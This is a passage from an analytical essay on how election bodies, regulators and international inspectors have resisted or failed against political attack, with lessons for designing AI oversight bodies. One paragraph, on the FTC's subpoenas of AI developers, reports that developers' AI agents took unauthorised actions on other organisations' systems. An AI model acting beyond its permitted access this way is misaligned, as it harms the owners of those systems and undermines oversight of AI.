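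His coalition had a "Plan B" ready, a package of ordinary laws that needed only a simple majority. The lower house passed it within hours of receiving it. INE estimated that the package would eliminate about 85% of its permanent career posts, including most of its local staff. The government replied that INE was wasteful and that the country could run honest elections for less. The complaint had some basis, since Mexican elections are expensive, but cuts on that scale a year before a presidential election would have made it much harder to train poll workers and keep the voter roll accurate.

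Huge crowds marched in defence of INE in November 2022 and again on 26 February 2023, when they filled Mexico City's main square. The main part of the Plan B law still took effect in early March.

INE and opposition legislators challenged the law in the Supreme Court. On 24 March Justice Javier Laynez suspended the main part of it until the court could rule, which allowed INE to keep its staff. On 22 June nine of the eleven justices voted to annul it, one more than the eight needed. They did so because Congress had rushed the bill through without giving legislators time to read and debate it. The court never decided whether such deep cuts would have been constitutional if Congress had followed the rules.

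INE's constitutional status helped because it allowed the institute to sue in its own name. It also helped that the opposition parties, which could not win the vote, had enough seats to bring a case. In Mexico, a third of the members of either chamber can ask the Supreme Court to annul a federal law.

The protection has since weakened. The terms of INE's president and three other councillors ended on schedule in April 2023. The parties could not agree on replacements, so the lower house drew lots from shortlists. Critics complained that INE's new president had relatives in the governing party. After its election victory in 2024, the governing coalition amended the constitution to make judges stand for election and to stop courts, including the one that saved INE, from reviewing constitutional amendments. In August 2025 President Claudia Sheinbaum appointed a commission to prepare another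 electoral reform.

### Brazil's electoral court

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court runs elections and judges disputes about them. The Supreme Court chooses three of the electoral court's seven members from among its own justices, and one of those three serves as the electoral court's president. A national leader who dislikes the electoral court therefore cannot simply dismiss its head.

President Jair Bolsonaro spent years claiming, without evidence, that Brazil's electronic voting machines were open to fraud. In 2021 the lower house rejected an amendment he supported that would have added printed ballots. In July 2022 he repeated the claims to foreign ambassadors. When he narrowly lost the election that October, the electoral court announced the result the same evening. The speaker of the lower house, a Bolsonaro ally, quickly accepted it, as did many foreign governments.

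Each machine prints a tally when voting ends, and officials post a copy at the polling station. Parties can compare these copies with the totals the court publishes online. To change the national result unnoticed, someone would have to alter the copies as well as the central count. In November Bolsonaro's party asked the court to discard votes from older machines, but only in the presidential runoff. The same machines had counted votes in the first round, when the party did well in the congressional elections. The court rejected the request and fined the party about 23 million reais.

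Some of the court's critics do not support Bolsonaro. Ten days before the runoff, the court gave its president, Alexandre de Moraes, power to order online platforms to remove, usually within two hours, copies of posts it had already judged false. It also postponed the release of a documentary about the 2018 stabbing of Bolsonaro until after the vote. Judge Cármen Lúcia supported the postponement as an exceptional measure but said censorship must not return. Moraes was also leading Supreme Court investigations into Bolsonaro's supporters, so he held a great deal of power over one side of the contest.

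These objections matter even to people who think the count was honest. A body that defends itself with emergency powers may find it hard to give them up, and half the electorate may stop trusting it. The fast count and public tallies protected the result without restricting anyone's speech, but they would not have stopped a coup. In 2025 the Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro of plotting one, after former heads of the army and air force testified that they had refused to take part.

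### Comparing the survivors with the bodies that fell

The three cases had different combinations of protection.

| Source of protection | NABU and SAPO, 2025 | INE, 2023 | Brazil's electoral court, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public visibility | High: protests began within hours | High: large marches, but the law still passed | High: voters across the country used its machines |
| Outside money or membership at stake | High: EU accession, EU and IMF funds | Low | Moderate: quick foreign recognition, but no formal conditions |
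| Courts able to act in time | Not tested, because parliament acted first | High: suspension within weeks | High: the body was itself a court |
| Allies in parliament | Few on 22 July, many after the protests | Enough to block an amendment and bring a court case | Enough to reject printed ballots |
| Evidence already published | Some: charges against Chernyshov, reports about Mindich | Some: INE's estimate of the job losses | High: tallies from every polling station |

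Public visibility was high in all three cases, but it cannot be enough to protect an oversight body. Indonesia's parliament weakened the KPK even though it was famous, but the biggest protests came afterwards. Greece's ADAE was at the centre of a national scandal, yet the European Parliament only criticised the replacement of ADAE's members. The EU could delay both money and membership for Ukraine, but it had less to withhold from Greece, which was already a member.

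Mexico offers the best comparison, because INE and INAI both had constitutional autonomy and faced the same president. INE survived in 2023, when the coalition lacked a two-thirds majority, and INAI was abolished once the coalition could amend the constitution. INE was also much better known, but Plan B passed anyway. The blocking minority and the court seem to explain more of the difference than INE's fame does.

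The protection a body needs therefore depends on how it is attacked. A court could annul an improperly passed law in Mexico, but it could not save INAI from a constitutional amendment. Protests worked in Ukraine when parliament could quickly repeal the law it had just passed. They might do less against an investigation of a single detective, because there is no vote to reverse and few people hear about it.

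Eight or so cases are too few to settle whether the five conditions matter. Each condition can be present or absent, which gives 32 possible combinations, and most of these have no example. Anyone who draws up a list of conditions after reading about survivors will also tend to find that survivors meet them. The list would be more convincing if researchers could use it to predict how new attacks would end. Birch and Van Ham found that courts and media can partly make up for a weak election commission, which supports the list, but only for elections.

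### Which protections an AI body could count on

An AI oversight body would start with little public visibility. Millions of people carry INE's card, but hardly anyone would use an AI testing institute's reports directly. Few Ukrainians ever deal with NABU either, yet the public understood that it investigated powerful people and that the government wanted to stop it. An AI body could win support the same way if its findings were about things people recognise. The invented Model Inspection Office would find it easier to rally the public over a benefits system that wrongly rejects one applicant in ten than over a low score on a technical test.

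Technical work also makes quiet interference harder to notice. Parliament voted on the Ukrainian law on a known date, so people knew when to protest and what to demand. When a minister delays an AI report, there may be no such event to protest. A statute could create one by setting a publication date and requiring the minister to explain any delay publicly.

Dependence on foreign money would protect some AI oversight bodies but not others. Ukraine depended heavily on its partners, yet the EU reportedly gave way there on a less visible issue. A government that hosts the leading AI developers can weaken its testing institute without a foreign lender's permission. A smaller country might hesitate to do so if its companies could sell abroad only while foreign regulators trusted its tests. Those regulators would have to make the institute's independence a condition of market access and enforce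 it, even against a country whose cooperation they needed.

Courts are more likely to help a body that has a statute and the right to sue. INE had both. The early suspension mattered as much as the final ruling because staff who leave are hard to replace. An institute that a minister created by administrative decision may have no legal right to defend. Judges would also have trouble assessing whether a budget cut had damaged secret technical work. They could more easily decide whether parliament had followed its own procedures, as the Mexican justices did.

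An AI oversight body cannot control how many legislators support it, but its statute can give a supportive minority more power to help. Mexico let a third of the members of either chamber challenge a law. An AI body's statute could give a similar share of legislators the right to question its director or read an unpublished report under security rules. This would help little if every party wanted the national AI industry left alone.

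An oversight body has the most control over evidence it publishes in advance. NABU was most exposed in July 2025, when it had gathered much of its evidence in the Energoatom case but had not released it. An AI evaluator would face the same danger between discovering a flaw and reporting it, and could shorten that period by publishing in stages. For work that must stay secret, it could give sealed copies to a parliamentary committee and publish a digital fingerprint of each report, which is a short code calculated from the text that changes if the text is altered even slightly. Outsiders would then know that a report existed and could check later whether anyone had altered it. They still would not know its contents, so they would need someone with access to the sealed copy who was willing to object.

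## What courts have ruled on removing regulators

Mexico's Supreme Court saved the election institute in 2023 without deciding how independent it had to be. The highest courts of the European Union and the United States have ruled directly on whether a government may supervise or dismiss a regulator. They heard much the same argument about democratic accountability but reached nearly opposite answers.

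### Three European rulings on "complete independence"

The EU's 1995 data protection directive, which the GDPR later replaced, required national authorities to act with "complete independence" but did not define the phrase. The European Commission, which can sue member states for breaking EU law, sued three of them over this requirement in the EU's Court of Justice.

The first case, decided in March 2010 (C-518/07), concerned the German authorities that oversaw private companies' use of personal data. State governments supervised these authorities and could overturn their decisions. Germany argued that the directive required independence only from the companies, and that in a democracy officials should answer to ministers, who answer to parliament.

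The court rejected both arguments. It held that the risk of political influence was enough to break the rule, so the Commission did not have to show that any ministry had interfered. An authority that knows a ministry can overturn its decisions may start making the decisions the ministry wants, which the court called "prior compliance". The judges also noted that a state government might be a company's business partner or want its databases for tax collection or policing.

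The court said that a regulator can be democratically accountable without taking orders. Parliament or the government can choose its leaders, the law can define its powers and require it to report to parliament, and courts can review its decisions. The German states later changed their laws, and most of them gave the work to data protection commissioners elected by the state parliament.

In Austria's case (C-614/10, October 2012), the EU Court of Justice held that a regulator's freedom from instructions was necessary but not enough. Under Austrian law, members of the data protection commission already took no instructions, but the member who ran its daily business was a federal official with a superior in the government. The commission's staff belonged to the Federal Chancellery, which the commission was supposed to oversee, and the chancellor could demand information about any of its work.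 The court did not require a separate budget. Austria reduced the chancellor's power over the commission in 2013 and replaced the commission with a new authority in January 2014.

Hungary's parliament elected András Jóri as data protection commissioner in 2008 for six years, but a new constitution abolished his office at the end of 2011, almost three years early. A new authority headed by Attila Péterfalvi took over the next day. The government called this a reorganisation. In April 2014, the EU Court of Justice ruled (C-288/12) that a country may reorganise its regulators but must let the person in office finish the term, unless the existing legal grounds for removal apply. Otherwise, fear of losing their posts in a reorganisation could lead commissioners to obey the government in advance.

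The government apologised to Jóri and paid him compensation, but he did not return and Péterfalvi stayed in office. In 2022 the new authority concluded that Hungary's security services had used the commercial spyware Pegasus lawfully, including against journalists. This may reflect Hungary's permissive surveillance law as much as any reluctance to criticise the government.

The ruling helped Jóri's counterparts elsewhere more than it helped him, because in 2016 the GDPR made protection against early dismissal law across the EU. AI regulators do not automatically get this protection. The EU's AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", which is weaker wording that the three rulings do not cover.

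### The end of protection for American agency heads

American law used to protect many regulators from dismissal. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices. The law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt claimed none of these.

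In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Roosevelt, reasoning that the FTC's work resembled that of a legislature or a court, so its members did not have to answer to the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that courts at first applied this precedent broadly to multi-member boards. Congress created dozens of agencies on the same pattern.

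In March 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission, including Rebecca Slaughter, saying that their service did not fit his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Slaughter's dismissal by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion starts from the constitution's grant of "the executive Power" to a single president. No president can carry out every law alone, so officials do it on the president's behalf. If the president cannot dismiss them, Roberts argues, voters do not know whom to blame when officials do the job badly. The founders knew this problem from state governments run by councils, and Alexander Hamilton warned that divided executive power "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". Roberts adds that Congress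 accepted the president's power to dismiss department heads in 1789 and that early presidents of all persuasions agreed.

Roberts also doubts that independent agencies were ever free of politics. He writes that protecting them from the president often makes them more subservient to Congress. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases itself and sues companies, and the majority considers all three executive work.

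Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, argues in dissent that the constitution does not mention a presidential power of dismissal. On her reading, Congress decided in 1789 only that the president could dismiss an official without the Senate's consent, not that Congress could never limit the reasons for dismissal. Congress has limited those reasons for powerful commissions since 1887, and more than a dozen presidents have accepted those limits.

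Sotomayor agrees that accountability matters but thinks stability and impartiality do too, and that elected politicians should decide how to balance the three. Presidents already influenced the FTC by choosing its chair and shaping its budget, and they could dismiss a member who neglected the job. She adds that other safeguards depend on protection from dismissal. For example, a rule that no party may hold more than three of the five seats does little if the president can dismiss everyone from the other party. By the time of the ruling, the FTC had only two members left.

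The European court held national governments to the complete independence that EU legislation required. The American justices decided whether the constitution allows Congress to grant independence at all, so Congress cannot reverse their ruling with an ordinary law.

The two courts also disagreed about accountability. Germany's argument was close to Roberts's, but the European court thought that appointments, reports and judicial review could keep a regulator accountable without a power to dismiss it. Roberts has a point that voters struggle to hold a commission responsible, but his argument is weaker for a body that examines the government's conduct. A president who dismisses its head for reporting a failure leaves voters with less of the information they need to hold the president accountable.

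### An exception for the central bank

On the same day, the court protected one institution, the Federal Reserve. According to the Associated Press' *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can keep her job for now* (2026), Trump had tried to dismiss Cook, a Fed governor, in August 2025 over alleged mortgage fraud before she took office, which she denies. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to let her stay while her lawsuit continued. Only Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases.

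Roberts reasoned that the founding generation kept the first national banks out of the president's control because even a suspicion of political manipulation could ruin confidence in them. The Federal Reserve follows in that tradition, so Congress may protect its governors from removal.

The court also explained what for-cause protection requires at the Federal Reserve. Judges may review the president's reason, which must be substantial. They should consider how serious the alleged misconduct is and whether it relates to the governor's duties. The governor must also receive an explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond before the final decision. Trump's social media post demanding Cook's resignation did not meet this standard, but he may try again if he follows the proper procedure.

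These standards could help anyone drafting a removal clause for a state regulator or one in another country. A federal AI regulator could not easily claim the same exception, because it has no eighteenth-century predecessor. Putting AI regulation inside the Federal Reserve would also be legally risky, because the court warned in a footnote that its ruling does not endorse giving the central bank new regulatory powers with little connection to monetary policy.

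### Options for an American AI regulator

*Slaughter* clearly applies to a federal agency that licenses AI models, writes binding rules or fines developers. Giving the agency several members from both parties would not protect them from removal. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) concludes that presidents can now dismiss the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will.

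A body that only tests models and gives advice is more likely to fall outside the ruling. The U.S. Supreme Court left open the possibility that Congress can still protect an agency that exercises "no part of the executive power". It also cited an older distinction between suing lawbreakers and gathering information for Congress. But the majority also describes investigating companies as executive work, so a body that can force developers to hand over their models is at greater risk than one that tests models by agreement. Sotomayor expects the ruling to reach even the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents but cannot fine anyone. The privacy board's pending case may show how judges treat a body that can only advise.

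A federal testing body would probably be safest inside Congress. Roberts writes that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own work, as long as it does not "foist" them on the president. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, already works this way. But the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not enforce the law. If the invented Model Inspection Office belonged to Congress, it could publish its finding about benefit claims but could not fine developers. It would also depend on congressional leaders for money and on the executive branch for classified information.

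Congress can still protect some aspects of an agency that the president controls, but fixed terms are now among the weakest protections. In *Cook*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that a term without removal protection limits how long an official can serve but doesn't guarantee that the official will serve that long.

Reporting duties are more useful because they bind whoever replaces a dismissed director. The statute should specify both when the reports are due and what they must contain, such as which models the agency tested and which findings it withheld. Otherwise, a director who defers to the government could meet the deadline with a report that discloses almost nothing.

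Congress can provide money for several years at a time, which protects an agency from budget cuts but not from a head who doesn't want to spend it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve instead of annual budgets, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. But presidents have been able to dismiss its director at will since 2020, and in February 2025 an acting director declined to request the next instalment of funding.

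Rules protecting career staff from dismissal survive for now. Jones Day (2026), an American law firm, writes that *Slaughter* does not directly address these rules but could be used to argue that the president can dismiss career staff too. Gillian Metzger, a law professor quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found it notable that the majority mentioned no exception for career staff. Presidents can also reclassify jobs as policymaking positions, which lack the usual protection. In a separate opinion agreeing with the majority, Justice Neil Gorsuch cites a 2026 rule that reclassified tens of thousands of jobs this way. An AI agency could reduce this risk by keeping its evaluators' jobs strictly technical.

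*Slaughter* concerns the powers of the US president, so states may still protect their own AI regulators from removal by their governors. Congress could, however, override the state laws those regulators enforce. Private verifiers are not the president's subordinates either, but the head of any federal agency that licensed them would be. A body set up as private can also still count as part of the government. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated the board that oversees company auditors this way, even though Congress had set it up as a private non-profit.

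### Agencies that act for the president

A president who controls an agency can use it to go after a company or to keep quiet about one. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents, including some on safety incidents and safeguards. Axios reported that the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

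The FTC had ordinary reasons to investigate, since both companies' AI agents had taken unauthorised actions on other organisations' systems that year. The reports do not show that the White House chose the targets. But the FTC's leaders know that the president can dismiss them for pursuing a company or for leaving it alone. That makes even a justified investigation harder to trust, and a developer with friends in the White House may expect gentler treatment.

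Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers* quotes Trump praising the *Slaughter* ruling for "greatly increasing Presidential Power". Gorsuch worries about the same effect, writing that a company out of favour might survive an investigation by one agency, but not a new rule from a second and a prosecution arising from a third. Congress would struggle to take these powers back because the president could veto the bill. An AI statute could limit the danger by defining violations narrowly and requiring the agency to prove them in court before collecting a fine.

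### What dismissed officials get back

Even officials who win in court may not get their jobs back.

| Official | Dismissal | Main ruling | In office during the case? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Humphrey, FTC | 1933 | 1935 | No | Won after his death; his estate could claim back pay |
| András Jóri, Hungary | End of 2011 | April 2014 | No | The Commission won; he received compensation |
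| Rebecca Slaughter, FTC | March 2025 | June 2026 | Only briefly | Lost |
| Lisa Cook, Federal Reserve | August 2025 (attempted) | June 2026 (interim) | Yes | Kept her post while the case continued |

By the time of the Hungarian ruling, Jóri had been out of office for 27 months, and his original term had less than six months left. For a body that tests AI models, a gap that long could cover several generations of the technology.

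Temporary orders can therefore matter more than final rulings, but they can change quickly. In 2025 lower courts reinstated Gwynne Wilcox, a member of the federal labour relations board, and Cathy Harris, a member of the board that hears federal employees' appeals. The Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire independent agency heads* reports that an appeals panel paused those orders and the full appeals court restored them by seven votes to four. The Supreme Court suspended them again on 22 May, according to SCOTUSblog's *Trump v. Wilcox*. Dwyer (2025) reports in *Supreme Court allows Trump firing of FTC commissioner* that in September the Court also let Slaughter's dismissal stand while it considered her case.

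A judge may also find a dismissal illegal and still leave it in place. Federal law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons before dismissing an inspector general, an official who investigates waste and misconduct inside a government department. In September 2025 a federal judge found that Trump had broken this law when he dismissed a group of inspectors general that January. She did not reinstate them, because he could give notice and dismiss them again a month later.

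Courts can do even less about pressure that never leads to a dismissal. Nobody can sue over an investigation that a nervous director decided not to open. The German ruling came closest to addressing this, because the court took away the state governments' power to overturn regulators' decisions without requiring proof that the governments had misused it.

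## The record of international inspectors and investigators

International inspectors usually have no judge to appeal to when a government refuses them entry, whereas judges in Luxembourg and Washington could at least give orders to the governments before them.

International inspectors have failed in three main ways. Some lost access to the places and people they needed to examine. Others could still have done the work but lost their leader or their mandate. And some reported accurate findings that nobody acted on.

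### How nuclear safeguards work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses inspections, known as safeguards, to check that states are not diverting nuclear material from power stations and laboratories into weapons. Safeguards depend on consent, since the agency's statute lets it apply them at the request of a state or of the parties to an agreement, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). Nearly every country without nuclear weapons has accepted them by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

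According to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear security, a national accounting authority first measures the nuclear material its country receives, produces, ships and loses, then reports the totals to the IAEA. Inspectors compare those reports with each facility's own records and measure the stock themselves. The IAEA says they may also take environmental samples and install seals and cameras, which show whether anyone has moved material between visits. In 2014 the agency received almost a million accounting entries from states and carried out more than 2,700 inspections and design checks (IAEA, 2015).

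Much of this comes down to a subtraction:

Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of enriched uranium, receives 100 kg and ships 80 kg. It should have 520 kg left. If inspectors find 519 kg, the missing kilogram may be residue in the pipes or a measurement error, so they compare it with the error they would normally expect. A gap of 15 kg would be much harder to explain. But this calculation covers only material the state has declared. If the state also enriches 50 kg in a secret plant, using ore it never reported, the declared figures still balance.

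### What Iraq hid before 1991

Iraq had belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969. Inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre twice a year, but the IAEA Bulletin (1992) reports that the declared facilities took up little more than a quarter of the site. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council discovered a large secret weapons programme. The Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war, cites an assessment that Iraq could have built its first nuclear weapon by 1993 if the Gulf War had not interrupted the programme.

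In November 1991 a British minister told parliament that the IAEA's reports had shown no significant diversion of material under safeguards, as Hansard's *HC Deb 13 November 1991 vol 198 cc524-5W* (1991) records. Those reports may have been largely accurate, since they covered only what Iraq had declared. The rules already kept inspectors away from the important buildings it had not declared, so Iraq did not need to threaten or expel anyone.

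The IAEA's board responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and lets them visit places the state has not declared as nuclear facilities. The IAEA later argued that Iraq could not have hidden most of its work at Tuwaitha from inspectors with these powers. The agency was defending its own reform, but the claim is plausible because inspectors were already visiting the site where so much of the hidden work took place. However, the Protocol is voluntary, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out, so the states with the most to hide can decline it.

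### North Korea's expulsions

Safeguards did better in North Korea, at least at first. Inspectors arrived in 1992, and their samples suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The United States then showed satellite pictures of two suspected waste sites to the IAEA's board. North Korea refused to let inspectors visit the sites and announced that it would leave the NPT, but suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its main plutonium facilities, and inspectors stayed to monitor them.

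In December 2002 North Korea removed the seals and cameras of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and expelled its inspectors. The following month it announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was fairly easy because any member can leave with three months' notice. The IAEA referred the case to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon. North Korea let inspectors back in 2007 and expelled them again in 2009.

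Expelling inspectors hurts the government that does it, because everyone can see that something is wrong. Iraq's neighbours had no such warning in the 1980s.

### Iran since 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and later that month the United States bombed three nuclear sites. Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, and the remaining inspectors left in early July.

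Some inspectors came back, and by November 2025 they had visited many of the sites that the attacks had not damaged, according to the IAEA (2025). The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. The IAEA (2026) stopped all field work in Iran that month and resumed in early June with a routine inspection of the Bushehr nuclear power plant. In June, Iran and the United States signed a preliminary deal to end the war. Al-Monitor's *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification* (2026) reports that the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, warned that an Iranian pledge not to build a nuclear weapon would need "very strong" verification.

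Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that the IAEA's only inspections in Iran in the quarter before its board's November meeting were at Bushehr. Iran had still not let inspectors into the bombed sites or explained what had happened to its highly enriched uranium.

The missing stock is about 440 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, a short technical step from the 90% that weapons need. Grossi has said it could be enough for ten bombs, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Inspectors should normally check such material every month, so by mid-November they had missed about 17 checks. They also do not know the exact location of Iran's newest enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which they had planned to see for the first time on the day the strikes began.

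Iran argues that it cannot discuss inspections while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear facilities. Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna (2026) blames the attackers for the gap in the IAEA's knowledge. Iran has also raised concerns about confidentiality, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. Western governments reply that Iran's obligations still apply. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *IAEA Board of Governors* states that a state cannot suspend these obligations under any circumstances. The United States, Britain, France and Germany say there is no technical reason to keep inspectors out.

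Iran is right that inspections were impossible during the bombing, but it has also not reported where the uranium is, which it could do without sending anyone into a damaged building. It may fear that the location would reach people choosing targets. If so, the IAEA can do little to reassure it, because the agency does not control the threats against Iran or what member states do with its reports. Iranian officials also say that the board's finding in June 2025 gave Israel a pretext to attack. Whether or not that is true, governments are less likely to admit inspectors if they think an honest report could help an enemy.

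### Removing a director: José Bustani

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) monitors the destruction of chemical weapons and inspects chemical plants. Its first director-general was José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat whom members re-elected unanimously in May 2000. Less than two years later, the United States, which paid 22% of the budget, wanted him removed.

American officials accused Bustani of mismanaging money, damaging staff morale and ignoring member states. The OPCW was in trouble. *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) cites a State Department estimate that it would carry out only 55% of its planned inspections that year. Bustani blamed chronic underfunding, and the United States itself had not paid all its dues.

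Bustani was also trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which could have sent OPCW inspectors there while the Bush administration was claiming that Iraq still had chemical weapons. John Bolton, a senior State Department official, led the campaign to remove Bustani. In 2005 Bolton's former deputy Avis Bohlen told the Associated Press that the Iraq initiative made Bolton decide Bustani "had to go". But she and another former official said the idea of removing Bustani had not come from Bolton, and the other official recalled earlier complaints in the bureau about mismanagement. The Iraq initiative and concerns about mismanagement were probably both real motives for the removal.

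The United States first proposed a motion of no confidence in Bustani to the OPCW's 41-member executive council. Seventeen members voted for it, five voted against and 18 abstained. The motion failed because it needed the votes of two-thirds of all members. The United States then called a special session of the full membership, where two-thirds of the votes cast would be enough. In April 2002 the session dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. That was 87% of the votes cast, but only a third of the OPCW's 145 members. The council motion, with 77% of the votes cast, would also have passed under the special session's rule.

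Concern about funding may have influenced the result. American officials had hinted that the United States would withhold its dues if Bustani stayed, and Brugger reports speculation that some governments went along with the dismissal to protect the organization's budget.

Bustani appealed to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes at many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the dismissal was a political decision outside the tribunal's jurisdiction. The tribunal rejected this argument in *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, and ruled the dismissal unlawful. It found the stated reasons "extremely vague" and held that members could not have "unfettered discretion" to dismiss a director, because this would expose officials to political pressure. Grave misconduct might justify a dismissal, but only after the director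 had defended their case before an independent body.

The tribunal awarded Bustani his lost salary and €50,000. He had not asked to return, and the OPCW had already chosen a successor in July 2002 (Gordon 2002, *New OPCW Head Appointed*).

A powerful member state cannot always block an official's reappointment. In 2005 the United States opposed a third term for the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, who had contradicted its claims about Iraq. It found little support and dropped its objection, and the board reappointed him.

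### Mandates that ended with a veto

In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint investigation with the OPCW to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. The investigators blamed government forces for several attacks and the Islamic State group for others. In October 2017 Russia, an ally of the Syrian government, vetoed an extension of the investigation's mandate. Two days later the investigators blamed the government for a sarin attack that had killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed two more attempts to renew the mandate in November, and the investigation ended.

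Other governments then moved the job of identifying who was behind chemical attacks to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), where Russia had no veto. In June 2018 OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to give it that power. Russia argued that this went beyond the treaty and intruded on the Security Council's authority. That November it opposed a budget that included money for the new investigation team, but the budget passed 99 to 27. In 2020 the team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017, and further reports followed. Syria refused to let the investigators into the country, so they relied on evidence such as interviews, samples and satellite images.

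The OPCW also faced accusations from two of its own former inspectors, who said that managers had suppressed their doubts about an alleged chlorine attack in Douma in 2018. An inquiry concluded that the two had incomplete information, and the OPCW's new investigation team later blamed the Syrian air force. Critics did not accept the inquiry as independent because the OPCW's director-general had commissioned it. An outside review might have been more convincing.

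The UN's panel of experts on North Korea also depended on the Security Council. From 2009 its eight experts reported on how the country evaded sanctions. By early 2024 they were examining reports that North Korea was supplying Russia with weapons for its war in Ukraine. That March, 13 of the Council's 15 members voted to renew the panel and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the renewal. Russia said the panel had lost its objectivity and the sanctions needed an expiry date. The panel closed at the end of April.

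In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the work. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, and a second that October covered North Korean cybercrime. Russia cannot veto the team, which can also use its members' intelligence. But Russia and China can dismiss it as a Western project more easily than they could the old panel, which included experts from both countries.

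### Guatemala's international prosecutors

Guatemala and the UN agreed in 2006 to create the International Commission against Impunity in Guatemala (CICIG) because criminal networks had infiltrated the country's police and courts. CICIG helped local prosecutors investigate these networks and took part in trials under Guatemalan law. The UN secretary-general appointed its commissioner and foreign donors paid for it, so it was much better protected from the government than most domestic anti-corruption agencies are. But its mandate lasted only two years at a time, and the president had to request each extension.

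CICIG contributed to more than 400 convictions. In April 2015 it helped expose a customs fraud ring. President Otto Pérez Molina had been reluctant to extend CICIG's mandate, but requested an extension a week later under pressure from the public and the United States. Investigators then linked him to the fraud, and he resigned in September. A court convicted him in 2022.

His successor, Jimmy Morales, campaigned on the slogan "neither corrupt nor a thief". In August 2017 CICIG and the attorney general asked to have his immunity lifted so they could investigate his campaign funding. Two days later he ordered the commissioner, Iván Velásquez, to leave the country, but Guatemala's Constitutional Court blocked the order. In 2018 Morales refused to renew CICIG's mandate and barred Velásquez, who was on a trip abroad, from returning. In January 2019 he announced that he was ending the agreement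 immediately. The court suspended that decision too, but international staff had already left, and the mandate expired in September.

Some critics disliked CICIG's long pre-trial detentions, and some Guatemalans objected to foreigners working on criminal cases. Polls still showed that most of the public trusted it. That trust didn't keep it open, partly because Morales only had to wait for its mandate to expire. The United States, which had pressed Pérez Molina to keep CICIG, objected much less strongly in 2018.

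CICIG's Guatemalan colleagues suffered more than its foreign staff, who could go home. In 2021 the attorney general dismissed Juan Francisco Sandoval, who led the prosecution unit that had worked with CICIG, and Sandoval fled the country. Dozens of other prosecutors and judges went into exile. An international AI inspectorate that relied on local engineers or whistleblowers could leave them in similar danger.

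### Findings that nobody acted on

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. Robert Kelley, an American nuclear expert on the IAEA's team, describes the team's findings in *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors*, published by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI. By early 2003 the team was highly confident that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme.

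The inspectors contradicted some of the most important American claims. The CIA argued that Iraq wanted aluminium tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Inspectors studied Iraq's purchasing records, factories and stockpiles and concluded that the tubes were for small military rockets. The United States also claimed that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. The IAEA waited months to see the documents behind this claim and showed within hours that they were crude forgeries.

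On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. When Kelley asked an American official why the team's findings were not reaching Washington, the official advised him to give up because "they don't want to hear what you have to say".

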